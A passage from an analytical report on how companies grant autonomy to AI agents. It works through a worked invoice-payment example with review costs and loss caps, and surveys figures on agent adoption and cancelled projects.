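| Act with approval | Makes each payment after a clerk approves it | Clerks catch errors planted to test them, and the payment limits pass their own tests |
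| Act autonomously | Pays routine invoices within those limits | None, but it returns to approval if sample checks find more errors |

At the second level, evidence on common errors builds up quickly. By comparing 10,000 proposals with the clerks' decisions in a month, the company could estimate a 1% error rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, provided the clerks were right.

Some companies could start gathering evidence before they have an agent. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) proposes using a company's existing event logs, which record how past cases moved through a process, to find the parts where autonomy is justified. It considers how well the logs cover a situation and how unpredictable and risky the process is at that point. An agent may behave differently from the staff in the logs, so the company would still have to test it.

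Evidence about rare disasters builds up too slowly for the company to rely on it. To be 95% confident that the monthly chance of a $20 million loss is below one in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 months, or 250 years, without one. A year of good results can justify reviewing fewer routine invoices, but it is almost no evidence that the cap on changed bank accounts is unnecessary.

An agent's good record also becomes less relevant when the company changes the model. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running because newer ones broke workflows that relied on the old models' behaviour. A staged approach therefore needs a way to return agents to an earlier stage. Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps discovered only after an incident. Demoting an agent can be a sensible response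 to new evidence, but it is better to find the problem in testing, before it causes an incident.

Gartner's announcement doesn't compare companies that widened access in stages with companies that didn't. Widening access in stages still makes sense for routine work, because common errors are easy to measure before they become expensive.

### Expecting better models to remove the need

A third position is that most limits are temporary because models are improving quickly. The invoice example partly supports this. If a better model cut the error rate from 1% to 0.1%, errors would cost $3,000 a month without review. Reviewing the riskiest tenth would raise the total cost to $4,840, so the company would save money by stopping the reviews.

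Agents have improved quickly enough to make such a change plausible. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. Within Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, according to jc-aiwiki. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in these results, and interventions may have fallen partly because users learned to give better instructions. Still, the agent evidently succeeded at more of the work with less help.

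Results on complete projects are less encouraging. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (November 2026) tested 15 models on a real company project to build a system that turns plain-language questions into database queries. Forward-deployed engineers work closely with a customer to find out what it needs and then build it, so the test withheld some requirements for the agents to discover. The strongest models discovered over 80% of the withheld requirements, but only 25% of attempts to deliver the system met all three acceptance criteria.

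The 25% figure comes from a single project and covers both weak and strong models. Part of the difficulty was finding out what the customer wanted, which is similar to the problem in *RecSys Factory*. The study recommends human review of the requirements and the plan, and clear specifications for budgets and production checks.

Better models also reduce the need for review more than the need for caps. If the new model makes the $20 million loss ten times less likely, the expected loss without a cap is still $2,000 a month, compared with $10 with one. If the cap rarely delays a genuine payment, the company has little reason to remove it. Better models should therefore lead companies to drop routine reviews first and keep the caps on their largest possible losses.

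### How many companies use agents

Estimates of how many companies use agents vary widely, mostly because surveys count different things. In mid-2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 IT leaders at organisations with at least 250 employees. Three-quarters were piloting or deploying some form of agent or had already done so, but only 15% were considering fully autonomous ones. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* cites another survey in which 17% of organisations had deployed agents and more than 60% expected to do so within two years.

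McKinsey's survey, from May and June 2026, asked whether companies were scaling agents in at least one part of the business.

| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2025 | Piloting, deploying or already using some form of agent | 75% |
| Gartner, 2026 | Already deployed agents | 17% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, 2026 | Scaling agents, revenue of $1 billion or more | 40% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, 2026 | Scaling agents, smaller companies | 22% |
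| Forrester, 2026 | Leaders who say they are adopting agents | About 75% |

Forrester says only a small minority of companies have agents beyond simple chatbots in meaningful production. LangChain's figure of 57% with agents in live use came largely from small technology firms.

Growth is clearest among large companies, where the share scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share among smaller companies stayed at 22%. This might be because large companies can spread the cost of security staff and testing over more work, although the survey doesn't establish this.

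Even a company that is scaling agents may use them in only one department. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* found that IT was the most common, with 12% of respondents reporting that they were scaling agents there, followed by knowledge management at 11% and software engineering at 10%. Manufacturing came last at 3%. This may be because mistakes in a factory can be expensive and hard to undo, which would fit the pattern in Pan and colleagues' study, or because many of the companies surveyed probably have no factories.

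### Cancelled projects and their causes

In June 2025, Gartner predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. Its announcement reported a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but the poll measured their organisations' investment, so it isn't evidence about cancellations. The forecast period doesn't end for another year, and the 2026 adoption surveys don't test the forecast because they don't count cancelled agent projects.

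This forecast is about the share of projects that companies will cancel for any of several reasons. Gartner's later prediction about demoted agents, made in 2026, also gives a figure of 40%, but for the share of enterprises that will withdraw or restrict agents because of poor governance. An enterprise with 50 agents could presumably count towards that figure by demoting one of them.

Hale (2026) reports in *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'* that over half of firms have abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. This figure is closer to a count of cancellations, but it covers AI in general, not only agents, and a firm with unclear goals might cancel a project even if it trusted the technology.

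Gartner attributed the cancellations it expected to rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. Only the last is directly about trust, but evidence from 2026 supports all three. In McKinsey's survey, about 20% of respondents said operating costs had limited their company's use of AI, and about 10% said costs had limited its use of agents.

Weak returns appear to be more common. The share of McKinsey's respondents who attributed any operating profit to AI stayed at 37%, even as more companies scaled it. In a Gartner report, only 3% of organizations said they had met their goals for productivity and savings (Moore, 2026, *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity*). Both figures cover all AI. On agents specifically, Forrester's report, quoted by Ensono, calls proving value "the primary barrier to scale" and says that even technically successful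 pilots rarely have the economic impact executives want.

Concerns about risk also slow companies down. IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 senior executives between April and June 2026, and 75% reported that governance, risk or compliance had delayed action by AI, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*. IBM sells AI governance software, so it benefits if companies see governance as a bottleneck. A delay is much less serious than a cancellation, and some delays may have prevented accidents.

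Trust and returns are hard to separate because checking an agent costs money. Forrester uses the term "trust tax" for the cost of recording every autonomous action and being able to defend it to an auditor. Suppose the invoice agent saves $20,000 a month in staff time after its running costs. If the company reviews every invoice, it loses $23,000 a month even with the disaster capped, and might cancel the project for lack of value. If it reviews only the riskiest tenth, it gains $7,500 a month.

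A company can separate the two causes by asking whether the project would save money if the agent never made a mistake. This project would, so its problem is the cost of errors and checking, which better controls or a better model could reduce. If the agent would cost more to run than it saved even without mistakes, the company should cancel the project.
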